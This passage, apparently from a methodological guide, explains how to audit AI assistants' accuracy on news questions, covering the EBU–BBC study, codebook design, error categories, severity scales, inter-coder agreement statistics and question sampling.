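- The BBC had originally avoided questions that asked for a single fact, while the EBU's core questions included several, and these tended to produce the fewest problems. This would have exaggerated the improvement.
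- The EBU had to settle its questions further in advance to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing. This would also have flattered the newer results.
- The 51% is the figure the BBC originally published, when its form also asked about impartiality and the overall treatment of BBC content. An answer may therefore have had more ways to fail.

The EBU mentions "small differences in methodology" and presents the comparison as giving a sense of direction, which is about all it can support. A cleaner test would have put the original 100 questions to the same paid products again, leaving out any whose correct answers had changed, and mixed the old and new responses so that the journalists didn't know which were which.

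The EBU's report includes no response from the companies whose products it tested. According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, Reuters contacted the companies for comment on the findings.

There appears to have been no later round. The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but it was still using the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The 2026 study by Suzgun and colleagues also drew its questions from BBC reporting, but it tested different products and did not repeat the journalists' ratings.

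The time needed for checking is a likely reason for the gap. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and the EBU accepts that the method relies too heavily on human reviewers to serve as a regular benchmark. The products have also changed since the study. The free version of ChatGPT that the journalists rated ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with a version of GPT-5 before the report came out. Even when quoted in late 2026, the 45% figure applies to free products from the spring of 2025.

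## Writing the codebook: units, error categories and severity

A codebook, the set of written rules that coders use to classify each piece of material, leaves less to individual judgment than the EBU's rating form did. Codebooks come from content analysis, a method social scientists use to turn newspapers, broadcasts or films into countable data. *Analyzing Media Messages*, a standard textbook by Riffe, Lacy and Fico (2005), defines the method in brief as assigning content to categories according to rules, then analysing the results statistically.

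### From a concept to a rule

Researchers usually start with a concept that is too broad to count. Fico, for example, studied how prominent state legislators were in news stories. Prominence could mean how high a name appears in a story, how much space the story gives to the person's words, or whether it includes their photo. Fico counted the first legislator each story named. Coders can apply that rule consistently, but it captures only part of what prominence means. "Accuracy" has the same problem, since it could cover wrong dates, altered quotations, missing context or all of these.

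After choosing what to count, the researchers define the unit that gets a label and write the categories. Each category needs a definition and rules for what to include and exclude, including where the excluded cases should go. Examples are most useful for borderline cases. Coders might need one to classify an answer that gives the Eiffel Tower's height without the antenna, but not an answer that puts the tower in Rome.

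The next step is to test the rules. According to Riffe and colleagues, many researchers pilot their instructions while still writing them, then train the coders, measure how well they agree, and refine the instructions again. *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) recommends that coders practise on material that resembles the study's but is not part of it, and that at least one coder should not have helped develop the codebook. Whoever wrote a rule remembers its purpose and may apply it correctly even if it is poorly worded, so it takes an outsider to expose the problem. Coders also tend to settle hard cases in conversation and don't always add these decisions to the codebook, so another team using the written rules could get different results.

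Once the rules work, the researchers freeze them so that every answer is judged by the same standard. If the coders then disagree too much on the study material, Lacy and colleagues advise having new coders recode it, because the original coders have already seen the material and can no longer judge it independently. Without these steps, the data may be unreliable, and Krippendorff points out in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data leave researchers uncertain about what they are analysing.

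Auditors can borrow from older codebooks but will rarely find one that fits. The Content Analysis Guidebook Online, the companion website to Kimberly Neuendorf's textbook, includes codebooks for James Bond films, personal advertisements and eBay auctions in its *Human Coding Sample Materials*. According to the site, most researchers will need to tailor a codebook to each study.

### Choosing the unit

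Riffe and colleagues distinguish the *recording unit*, which the coder labels, from the *context unit*, which the coder must read to label it correctly. The context unit can be larger than the recording unit but never smaller. In an audit, the recording unit might be a single claim, such as "he resigned in January". The context unit would then include the question, the rest of the answer, the date and any cited pages, because the coder can't fully interpret the claim without them.

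The unit that researchers use in their statistics can also differ from the unit that coders label. If coders label individual claims, the auditor can still report the share of answers that contain a false claim. The auditor cannot calculate the share of false claims from labels on whole answers, because those labels do not record how many claims in each answer were wrong.

The formula for errors in newspaper stories also shows how much the choice between counting claims and counting answers matters. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, the probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The auditor could truthfully report that 3% of claims were false or that 46% of answers contained a false claim.

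Because real errors cluster, readers can't work out how often an answer contains a mistake from the claim-level error rate, even when they know the length of the answers. In 1,000 answers of 20 claims each, a 3% error rate means 600 false claims. These would affect only 30 answers (3%) if they filled whole answers, but 600 answers (60%) if no two fell in the same one.

Counting whole answers penalises an assistant that writes at length, but counting claims rewards padding. An answer that gets the main point wrong and adds 19 correct background facts has an error rate of only 5%. A good compromise is to label every claim and mark the ones that directly answer the question, so the auditor can report errors in those claims separately.

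Coders also need rules for splitting sentences into claims, a job that auditors increasingly give to software. For example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. A coder who treats the sentence as one claim may call it misleading, while one who splits it will find a true claim (climate change intensified 25 events) and one that is false as worded (researchers analysed 219).

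### Types of error

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), the companion to the EBU's study, has the most detailed list of errors in news answers. It describes 38 types of failure in seven groups, with examples that the broadcasters' journalists found.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | ChatGPT wrote that the UK and Europe had had only seven cases of bird flu, but this was the figure for the UK alone. |
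| Direct quotations | 4 | ChatGPT attributed a minister's description of the Ukraine minerals deal to President Zelensky. |
| Context | 3 | Copilot described the salvage of the yacht Bayesian without mentioning that a diver had died, which had delayed the work. |
| Opinion and fact | 2 | Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, though several economists had refuted it. |
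| Editorialisation | 1 | ChatGPT called Trump's methods for setting tariffs "simplistic" and attributed this to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had not used the word. |
| Sourcing | 14 | Perplexity cited a satirical website on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. |
| Operation | 6 | Perplexity replied in Bulgarian to a question in Ukrainian. |

The toolkit's definitions and examples are a good starting point for a codebook, but a codebook also needs rules for choosing between neighbouring types, and the toolkit has few. It lists the weather sentence above under omitted details, though a coder could reasonably call it a false statement. In another example, ChatGPT claimed that a Yle reporter's article described Viktor Orbán weakening the independence of Hungary's judiciary, which the article did not discuss. The toolkit lists this under key claims without a source, but it would fit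 equally well under sources that do not support the claim, or under lack of fidelity to sources, which belongs to the accuracy group. Two coders who agreed about what ChatGPT had done could therefore record it in different groups.

Yezza and colleagues state that their types are not mutually exclusive, and this affects how an auditor should count them. The six rating questions in the broadcasters' main study also allowed for several problems in one answer. The counts in EBU's appendix add up to 2,133 significant ratings from only about 1,220 answers, or roughly 1.75 for each answer with a significant issue. Anyone who counted each rating as a separate faulty answer would conclude that 79% of answers had a significant issue, when the true figure was 45%.

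The safest approach is to record each error type as a separate yes/no label and report how many answers have each one, without adding the counts together. If the auditor also wants a total number of errors, coders should enter each error once and label it with every type that applies.

### False, unfaithful or unsupported

Three problems are especially easy to confuse. A claim may be false, it may misrepresent the source the assistant cites, or it may have no support in any cited source. Coders can separate them by checking each claim against the facts and, separately, against the cited sources. The broadcasters' examples include nearly every combination of results from these two checks.

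| | Matches the cited source | Conflicts with the cited source | Has no source, or one that doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | No error | The EU has repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary (ChatGPT, citing an article on the EU's reluctance to criticise Hungary) | Orbán's leadership style has caused debate in Europe (Copilot, citing nothing) |
| **False** | NATO has 30 members (Copilot in 2025, citing an article from 2023) | US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered fentanyl-related goods (Gemini, citing a White House page on tariffs meant to punish inaction over fentanyl trafficking) | Shropshire has ordered poultry indoors (ChatGPT, citing a BBC article without this claim) |

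An audit of how often assistants misinform the public should take its error rate from the bottom row. A publisher may care more about the middle column, because even a true statement can misrepresent its journalism. The right-hand column matters to anyone who wants to check an answer. The combinations also give developers some idea of what to fix. Copilot reported its source on NATO correctly but needed a newer one, whereas Gemini had a suitable page on the tariffs but misreported it.

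The question about truth needs a third option, "undetermined", for claims that coders can neither confirm nor refute, since a missing source is not evidence that a claim is false. For example, ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF precise figures for China's exports, but the journalist could not find them in either cited source and found it nearly impossible to establish whether they were right. The EBU's journalists chose "don't know" for accuracy in 41 of the 2,709 answers.

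### How bad an error has to be

The EBU counts an inaccuracy as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", but does not specify who the reader is or what the error might lead them to do. Almost any error could mislead somebody, so coders will agree more easily on concrete consequences, such as whether a person who relied on the answer would miss a deadline or misunderstand a legal duty.

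Two of the EBU's examples would clearly count as serious on this basis. Gemini told the BBC that a new law would make it illegal to *buy* disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Someone who believed that answer might give up on surrogacy.

A severity scale for false claims could look like this:

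- **High:** a person who relied on the claim could miss a deadline, lose money, endanger their health or be wrong about what the law requires or allows. False accusations against an identifiable person or organisation also belong here.
- **Medium:** the claim gives a wrong answer to the question, without any of those consequences.
- **Low:** the claim is false in some other detail.

The rule about accusations exists because much of the harm from false news doesn't depend on what the reader does next. The rule won't settle every case. ChatGPT's mistake about when police reopened the Peter Sullivan investigation was unfair to the police, but coders could disagree about whether it amounts to an accusation. The codebook should include such cases as examples, with the decision and the reason for it.

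A scale with so few levels gives up detail so that coders agree more often. Riffe and colleagues describe a similar choice in a study of soap operas, where a researcher could code characters' ages reliably by using wide bands, such as 20 to 30. On the scale above, a small overpayment and a dangerous dose of medicine would both count as high, so an auditor of medical answers would need more levels at the top.

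Journalists and readers may also disagree about which errors are worst. In a BBC and Ipsos survey of UK adults, quoted in the EBU's report, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* similarly warns that such errors can damage confidence in the outlet named alongside them. These findings are about errors in general, so they do not show whether readers mind a misquotation more than a wrong date. An auditor could find out by showing people pairs of errors and asking which is worse.

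The survey does give auditors a reason to record whether an assistant attributes its mistake to a news outlet. When the EBU asked its journalists about this, they found that 288 of the 464 answers with a significant inaccuracy (62%) had at least one that involved the broadcaster's own content, which the assistant had cited. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the EBU's questions asked the assistants to use that content. Attribution is best coded separately from severity, since a false statement about the law is just as dangerous to the reader whether or not the assistant names a broadcaster.

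### Coding an answer about the Pope

On 30 May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio, and then said he had died on 21 April 2025. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia page about Francis for both sentences.

The answer contains three claims: Francis is the current pope, his birth name was Jorge Mario Bergoglio, and he died on 21 April. The first was false on 30 May, because Leo XIV had succeeded him, and the others were true. The error rate is one in three by claim, one in two by sentence, and 100% by answer. An auditor who separately reports the claims that answer the question would count this as a complete failure, because the only such claim here is the false one.

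The coder needs the Wikipedia page as it stood that day to decide whether Copilot misrepresented its source. If the page recorded Francis's death, Copilot's first claim conflicted with it. If it did not, the date of death must have come from somewhere else, and the citation for that claim was wrong. Auditors should therefore save the cited pages along with the answers.

The EBU classes the error as outdated information. It would also fit the toolkit's types for confused chronology and faulty reasoning, and possibly for lack of fidelity to sources, but it is a single mistake. The failure to name Leo XIV is part of the same mistake, so a coder who also recorded an omission would be counting it twice.

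A sensible rule for contradictions like this is that a true claim cancels a false one only if the answer explicitly withdraws the false one. A reader who reaches the second sentence may realise that something is wrong but still won't know who the Pope is, and one who stops after the first will have no warning. The coder can add a label for self-contradiction to distinguish Copilot's answer from ChatGPT's, which contained no hint of the error.

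On the scale above, the severity is medium, because Copilot gave the wrong answer but few people would lose money or break a law as a result.

### Replacing the accuracy question

The EBU's form asked, "How factually accurate is this response?" To answer, a journalist had to pick out the claims, check them, judge how serious any errors were and combine everything into one rating. If one journalist chose "some issues" and another "significant issues", the ratings alone would not show where they had parted ways. A codebook can turn the question into a series of smaller ones:

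1. Does the answer make any factual claim in reply to the question? If not, label it an abstention and stop.
2. Take each claim in turn. Could evidence show whether it is true? If not, treat it as opinion and move to the next claim.
3. Does at least one approved reference source cover the claim? If not, label it undetermined and move on.
4. Do the reference sources conflict on the point? If so, does the answer mention the disagreement or make clear whose account it is giving? Label the claim "dispute acknowledged" or "dispute hidden" and move on.
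5. Was the claim true on the date of the answer? If so, label it true and move on. If not, label it false.
6. Was the false claim true at some earlier date? If so, add the label "outdated".
7. Could the false claim have any of the consequences listed under high severity? If not, does it give a wrong answer to the question? Label it high, medium or low accordingly.
8. After the last claim, does the answer leave out a fact that the auditor listed in advance as essential? If so, record an omission.

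Outdated claims count as false even if the assistant copied them accurately from an old article. Coders should judge a claim that includes a date as of that date, so "NATO had 30 members in 2022" is true, though it may leave out what someone asking about NATO today needs to know. For fast-moving stories, the auditor should also set a grace period, such as ignoring any change that became public less than six hours before the answer. Otherwise each coder will have to decide how quickly an assistant should reflect new information.

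A claim counts as disputed only if there is a real conflict between sources that the auditor approved before coding began. A denial alone is not enough, because any politician could then make an established fact count as disputed by denying it. The list of sources is open to criticism, so the auditor should publish it.

Omissions are the hardest to code consistently, because a coder can always think of something else an answer could have included. Listing the essential facts before anyone reads the answers limits this problem. For the Bayesian, the list would include the diver's death and the resulting delay. Coders should record an omission only if the answer's statements on that point are true as worded, so they would code the sentence about 219 weather events as false.

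The codebook needs rules for abstentions because other kinds of response can look like them. If nobody knows the answer yet, "this is not known" is a correct reply, though a BBC journalist complained that assistants tended to fill the gap with explanation instead. Technical failures should have their own label, as when Copilot told RTBF that it would check and then produced nothing more. Gemini's statement to Yle that no NASA astronauts had been stuck in space is a false claim rather than an abstention, because two had spent nine months there instead of the planned eight days.

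The auditor should report abstentions separately and state whether the error rate's denominator includes them. If an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, its error rate is 10% of all questions but 11% of those it answered.

These steps take longer than choosing one of four ratings, and they still require some judgment, especially about which sources to approve and which facts are essential. But the auditor makes those decisions once, in writing, instead of leaving each coder to make them alone. If two coders still reach different results, the auditor can see from their labels at which step they disagreed and rewrite the rule for that step during the pilot.

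## Measuring agreement between coders

With a good codebook, people working independently give the same label to the same answer. Krippendorff calls this replicability. He distinguishes it from stability, whether one coder gives the same labels on a second reading, and from accuracy, whether the labels match a trusted standard. Auditors seldom have such a standard for new answers, so agreement between coders is usually the best evidence they can offer.

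### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which both coders gave the same label. It is easy to calculate, but it is often high for reasons unrelated to how well the coders did. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both pick the common label 90.25% of the time and both pick the rare one 0.25% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement on this task is slightly worse than chance.

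Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Coders who choose evenly at random will agree half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three.

In the two invented audits below, two coders labelled 100 answers as "error" or "fine" and agreed on 90 of them.

| | Common errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders chose "error" | 10 | 1 |
| Both coders chose "fine" | 80 | 89 |
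| Only the first coder chose "error" | 6 | 5 |
| Only the second coder chose "error" | 4 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In the rare-error audit, each coder found an error rate of 6%. But of the 11 answers that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only one. If the auditor published "6% errors, 90% agreement", most readers would not realize that the coders had flagged almost entirely different answers.

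### How the coefficients work

All three coefficients compare the coders' agreement with what chance would produce. They differ in how they estimate chance.

**Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each coder had handed out labels at random, at his or her own usual rates. In the common-error audit, the coders flagged 16% and 14% of answers, so Aₑ = 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.745, and kappa is 0.61. In the rare-error audit both flagged 6%, so Aₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. That leaves very little room between chance and the observed 0.90, and kappa is only 0.11.

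**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which is 0.10 in both audits. The expected disagreement Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 differ. The common-error audit has 30 "error" labels and 170 "fine" ones, so Dₑ = 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199) = 0.256, and alpha is 0.61. The rare-error audit has 12 and 188, so Dₑ is 0.113 and alpha is 0.12.

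Alpha pools the labels, so it treats the coders as interchangeable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa doesn't, and that kappa can be higher when one coder is systematically stricter than the other. The objection is sound, but the effect is usually small. If one coder flagged 30 of 100 answers and the other flagged 10 of those 30 and no others, kappa would be 0.41 and alpha 0.38.

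Alpha's bigger advantage is that it can handle more coders, missing labels and ordered scales. Krippendorff (2011) sets out the procedure in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. Each pair of labels for an answer has a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of labels the answer received, so an answer with four labels has twice the influence of one with two. An answer with a single label is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. In his example, four people label 12 items and leave seven of the 48 cells empty, and he still calculates an alpha of 0.74.

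An auditor should treat a label as missing only when a coder never labelled the answer. "Undetermined" is a verdict, and treating it as missing would remove every case in which one coder called a claim false and another found it impossible to check.

When labels are ordered, such as levels of severity, a disagreement gets more weight the further apart the two labels are. The ordinal version calculates this weight by counting how many times coders used the labels in between, adding half the uses of each of the two labels themselves, and squaring the total. Suppose coders assign 200 labels in total: 100 "fine", 40 "low", 40 "medium" and 20 "high". A disagreement between "fine" and "low" has a weight of (50 + 20)² = 4,900. One between "fine" and "high" has a weight of (50 + 40 + 40 + 10)² = 19,600, four times as much.

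The weight given to different disagreements can change the measured agreement a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when every disagreement counted equally. It was 0.76 in the ordinal version, which gives less weight to smaller disagreements, because most of the ratings that differed were only one step apart. Treating one-step disagreements as minor is reasonable for a scale of tone. In an accuracy audit, though, one of the steps separates answers that count towards the error rate from those that don't, so the auditor should also calculate agreement on that decision alone.

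**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With two labels it is

Aₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the average share of answers that the coders flagged. That comes to 0.255 in the common-error audit and 0.113 in the rare-error one, and so to AC1 values of 0.87 and 0.89. With *K* labels, the formula becomes the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) over all labels, divided by *K* − 1. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this estimate of chance can never exceed 0.5.

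### Rare errors and the choice of coefficient

As errors become rarer, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100% in kappa and alpha but 0% in AC1. The coefficients are therefore nearly equal on some data but differ sharply on data from an accurate assistant.

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described a paradox in which coders agree on nearly everything but still get a low kappa. Kilem Gwet (2008) gives an example in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Two raters classified 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agreed that 118 had it and disagreed about the other seven. Raw agreement was 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a coefficient almost identical to alpha when there are two coders, was −0.03.

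Gwet thinks such a result is plainly wrong and blames how the older coefficients handle chance. He argues that people guess only when they are unsure, so only some of their labels are random. He estimates how many are random from how the labels are spread across the categories. Coders who split their labels evenly between two categories may have been guessing a lot, while coders who gave nearly every item the same label probably guessed little.

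But coders can also give nearly everything the same label because they aren't paying attention. Suppose the second coder in the rare-error audit had stopped reading and marked all 100 answers "fine". Raw agreement with the first coder would rise from 90% to 94%, and AC1 from 0.89 to 0.94. Kappa would be 0 and alpha −0.03.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values, arguing that when one category is very common, the test of reliability is whether coders can agree on the rare one. They show that kappa is then close to the share of one coder's rare labels that the other coder also gave. Gwet's raters never agreed that a case lacked the trait, so their data contain no evidence that they could recognise such a case.

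The formulas reflect a disagreement about what reliability means. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability is simply the degree of agreement between judges and accuses him of redefining it. For Krippendorff, reliability is the extent to which the data can be trusted to represent something worth analysing. The coders in the rare-error audit agreed about most answers, but their labels are nearly useless for identifying the wrong answers.

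Zhao, Liu and Deng, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (2013), reviewed 22 coefficients, including raw agreement. According to a follow-up paper, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, they found that all 22 rest on unrealistic assumptions about how coders behave, and that Krippendorff's alpha relies on the most. Krippendorff replied that most of their discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". The complaint about assumptions is fair, since real coders do not draw labels from a pool. But alpha can still be useful to an auditor, even if it is a poor model of how coders think, as long as it is low when the labels can't support the published error rate.

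Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and two coders each catch 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag 5% of the correct ones. Each coder would flag about 88 answers, 40 wrong and 48 correct, and report an error rate of 8.8% when the true rate is 5%. The coders would agree on 89% of answers, with an AC1 of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.33. The high AC1 is a fair summary of the labels as a whole, since each coder got about 94% of them right, but the audit's result depends on the flags, and more than half of those are mistakes.

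Alpha or kappa is therefore the better choice for accuracy audits, though a low value needs careful interpretation when errors are few. In the rare-error audit, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.39 if both coders had chosen "error" on two of the ten disputed answers, one flagged by each coder. Because two answers can change kappa that much, the low value is weak evidence about the codebook.

Auditors should therefore publish the four counts so readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer. It also helps to report positive agreement, which is twice the number of answers both coders flagged, divided by the total number of flags. Positive agreement is 67% in the common-error audit and 17% in the rare-error one.

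### How much agreement is enough

Krippendorff's thresholds are the best known. In his 1980 textbook, he treated values above 0.80 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from a maker of software for coding text, summarises his 2019 advice as rejecting data below 0.667 and usually requiring at least 0.80.

These thresholds are conventions, and no calculation shows that conclusions become safe at 0.80. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff first described the lower boundary very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". They call judging what is adequate "little more than a black art". Medical researchers often use a more generous scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The common-error audit, with an alpha of 0.61, would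 just count as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale but fail Krippendorff's minimum.

A word without the number is therefore a poor way to report agreement. If the BBC was using Landis and Koch's scale when it called its reviewers' agreement "moderate", the alpha was below Krippendorff's minimum.

A fixed threshold is also harder to reach when errors are rare. An alpha of 0.80 would allow about five disagreements per 100 answers in the common-error audit, but about two in the rare-error audit.

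How much agreement an auditor needs also depends on what the audit will claim. Suppose the two coders who overestimated a 5% error rate as 8.8% also assessed an assistant with a true rate of 10%. They would measure its rate as 12.5%. Given enough answers, they would still rank the two assistants correctly, but they would greatly understate how much better one was. The correct ranking depends on the coders making mistakes at the same rate for both assistants, which is one reason to have the same coders label answers from every assistant without knowing which assistant gave each answer.

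### How many answers to double-code

Checking answers is slow, so auditors may want two coders to label only a sample and leave the rest to one. Krippendorff's 2019 textbook uses a formula by Bloch and Kraemer to decide how large the sample should be. For two coders it is

N = 2z² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) / (4*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − α)) − α],

where α is the lowest acceptable alpha, *p* is the share of labels in the category, and z is 1.65 for a 5% risk of accepting unreliable data. With four equally common labels, ATLAS.ti gives the result as 139 for an alpha of 0.80 and 81 for 0.667.

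Errors are usually much rarer than one in four. If 6% of labels are "error", the same formula requires about 470 answers for a minimum alpha of 0.80. Krippendorff also recommends a sample large enough that coders would be expected to agree on each label at least five times by chance. At 6%, that would take almost 1,400 answers, more than many audits collect.

An auditor with a few hundred answers should double-code all of them. In a larger audit, a random sample of several hundred is a sensible minimum. The auditor can also send the second coder some extra answers that the first coder flagged, mixed with unflagged ones so the second coder can't tell which are which. This shows how often a second person confirms a flag, but the auditor should leave the extra answers out of the alpha calculation because they would make errors look more common than they are.

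Alpha is an estimate, however large the sample, so it needs a confidence interval. Because its sampling distribution is unknown, Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping, which repeatedly samples the existing data with replacement and recalculates alpha each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the 40 newspaper articles, 10,000 repetitions gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the alpha of 0.76. They also gave a 95% probability that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70.

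When coders label claims, the computer should draw whole answers, each with all its claims. Claims from the same answer share a topic and often a source, so they aren't independent, and drawing them one by one would make the interval too narrow.

The intervals are often wide. The usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.39 to 0.83 for the kappa of 0.61 in the common-error audit, so with only 100 answers, the auditor can't tell whether the codebook is poor or good.

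### Agreement in fact-checking

Even trained coders with a clear task rarely reach agreement far above 0.80. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.68 for FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, and about 0.74 for SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims checked against research abstracts. The experts in the news benchmark NewsBench reached an alpha of only 0.39.

A single coefficient for a whole study can hide large differences in agreement between labels. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, had two people re-annotate 250 pairs of claims and evidence built from SciFact. A program had chosen evidence that was meant to relate to the claim without settling it. The annotators judged whether the evidence was insufficient, supported the claim, contradicted it, or was ambiguous, or whether the material was unusable. When both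 chose "insufficient", the researchers also compared their choice of subtype, such as evidence that covered only part of the claim or narrowly missed the point.

| Decision | Pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main label, five options | 250 | 94.4% | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Insufficient or not | 250 | 94.8% | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Exact subtype | 215 | 54.9% | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.45 |
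| Hard or easy subtype | 215 | 93.0% | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.84 |

The annotators agreed on the main label far more often than on the subtype. Most of the 97 disagreements about subtypes were between adjacent subtypes, and only 15 were over whether a case was easy or hard, where hard meant that the evidence was relevant but incomplete. Raw agreement on the main label needs correcting because nearly nine in ten pairs were insufficient, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 79%.

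*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a shared task on climate claims, found something similar when annotators sorted disinformation into narratives. Across all labels, kappa was between 0.75 and 0.82 for each pair of annotators. But for the three most frequent disinformation labels, positive agreement was only 0.57 to 0.59, even though that measure includes agreement by chance. Annotators agreed well on labels with obvious signs, such as claims about sea level or melting ice, and less well on labels that took more interpretation, such as the argument that climate solutions won't work.

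Auditors who use a detailed list of errors, such as the broadcasters' 38 types of failure, should expect the same pattern. Reporting alpha separately for each decision shows which results readers can rely on. If agreement on the detailed types is too low, the auditor can merge them into broader groups and use the original labels only to find examples.

### What adjudication repairs and what it hides

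After measuring agreement, the auditor still needs one final label for each answer. In adjudication, someone reviews the disagreements and settles them. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the two annotators together settled the 14 pairs on which their main labels differed.

Adjudication removes most of the coders' independent mistakes. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and two coders each miss a fifth of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about two of the wrong answers and both will wrongly flag about two of the correct ones. They will disagree on about 106 others, and an adjudicator who settles all of those correctly will bring the measured error rate back to about 5%.

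Adjudication does not make the original coding more reliable, so the auditor must calculate alpha from the labels the coders gave before discussing them. After the discussion, they agree on everything. The settled labels also no longer show which cases were difficult, so the auditor can publish the original labels next to them. If the coders settle disagreements by talking, the more senior or confident one may win. A third person who sees the evidence but not the earlier labels is a better judge.

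Adjudicators also never see the answers on which both coders made the same mistake. If the two coders above had both misread a rule and missed the *same* ten errors, they would have agreed more often, and adjudication would have caught none of them. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when coders have the same training, employer or politics. For this reason, Krippendorff warns against recruiting close acquaintances or people with an interest in the outcome. Two journalists from one newsroom might agree almost perfectly because they share its standards, so high agreement within each broadcaster would not have explained the EBU study's spread from 26% to 67%.

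Expert labels can be wrong even after a dataset's creators have finalized them. *DeepFact* (2026) compared an automatic fact-checker's verdicts with the labels in existing datasets and sampled 30 claims on which they differed. Experts relabelled these claims without knowing either verdict and agreed with the checker on 28. The sample included only disputed claims, so this result does not show that most labels in those datasets are wrong. The experts could also use search engines and language models, so they may have shared some of the checker's errors.

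Adding more coders of the same kind will not expose a shared bias. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two financial analysts, one who tends to recommend buying and one who tends to recommend selling. These analysts will agree less often than two like-minded ones, but their advice deserves more confidence when they do agree. An auditor could similarly pair a journalist with a subject specialist from outside the news industry. It also helps to include some answers whose errors the auditor already knows, either because the auditor planted them or because the person or organisation concerned has confirmed the facts. The share of these errors that the coders catch measures their accuracy directly, which agreement can't do.

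## Choosing the questions and stating the uncertainty

An audit that asks the wrong questions can misrepresent ordinary use, even if coders agree on every label. Auditors draw questions from a *sampling frame*, a list or source of possible questions, and each kind of frame favours some people over others.

### Where questions come from

| Source | Whom it represents | Whom or what it leaves out |
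|---|---|---|
| Search logs | People who type questions into a search engine | Follow-up questions, and long requests that people make only to an assistant |
| Published chat logs | People who let researchers record them in return for a free chatbot | Most users of the companies' own apps |
| Donated conversations | Users willing to hand over their history, often for money | People who value their privacy more, and products without an easy export |
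| Forum posts | People who discuss AI in public | Most users, and answers too ordinary to post |
| Experts' questions | Specialists' views of what matters | The vague or mistaken wording of laypeople |
| Synthetic questions | The documents used to generate them | Anything those documents don't cover |

Published chat logs contain real conversations, but their users are unusual. WildChat, for example, gave people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to have their transcripts collected. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that such logs skew towards technical users. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the latest version of WildChat runs from April 2023 to July 2025, so many of its questions about current events are out of date. Political conversations are also rare. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts them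 at 3.3–3.9% of WildChat and a similar log, LMSYS, so an auditor would have to read nearly 30 conversations to find one.

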